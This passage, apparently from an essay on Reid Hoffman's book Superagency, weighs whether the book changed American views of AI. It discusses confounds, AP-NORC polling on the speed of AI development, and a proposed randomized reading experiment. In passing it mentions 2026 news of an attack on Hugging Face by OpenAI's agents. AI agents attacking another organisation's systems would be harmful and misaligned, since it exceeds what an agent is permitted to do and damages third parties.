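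Opinion of AI might also have been worse without the books. Americans heard a great deal about AI from other sources in 2026, including news of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and pleas from the heads of AI companies for a slower pace. Comparing readers with everyone else wouldn't isolate the books' effect, because people who choose a hopeful book about AI were probably more hopeful already.

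AP-NORC's October 2026 question about the speed of AI development also doesn't separate Hoffman's supporters from his opponents. In September he had applauded a plan to slow progress on the most powerful models, so someone who had read and agreed with everything he wrote could have answered that AI was developing too fast.

An experiment could settle at least part of this. Researchers could give *Superagency* to several hundred people chosen at random, give a similar group a book about something else, and question both groups before they started reading and again six months later. They should also ask what people had done, such as whether they had tried an AI system, because Hoffman and Beato most wanted to get people to use AI. The experiment would cost far less than the trial of Khanmigo. At Porchlight's price, the first 500 copies would cost about $10,000.
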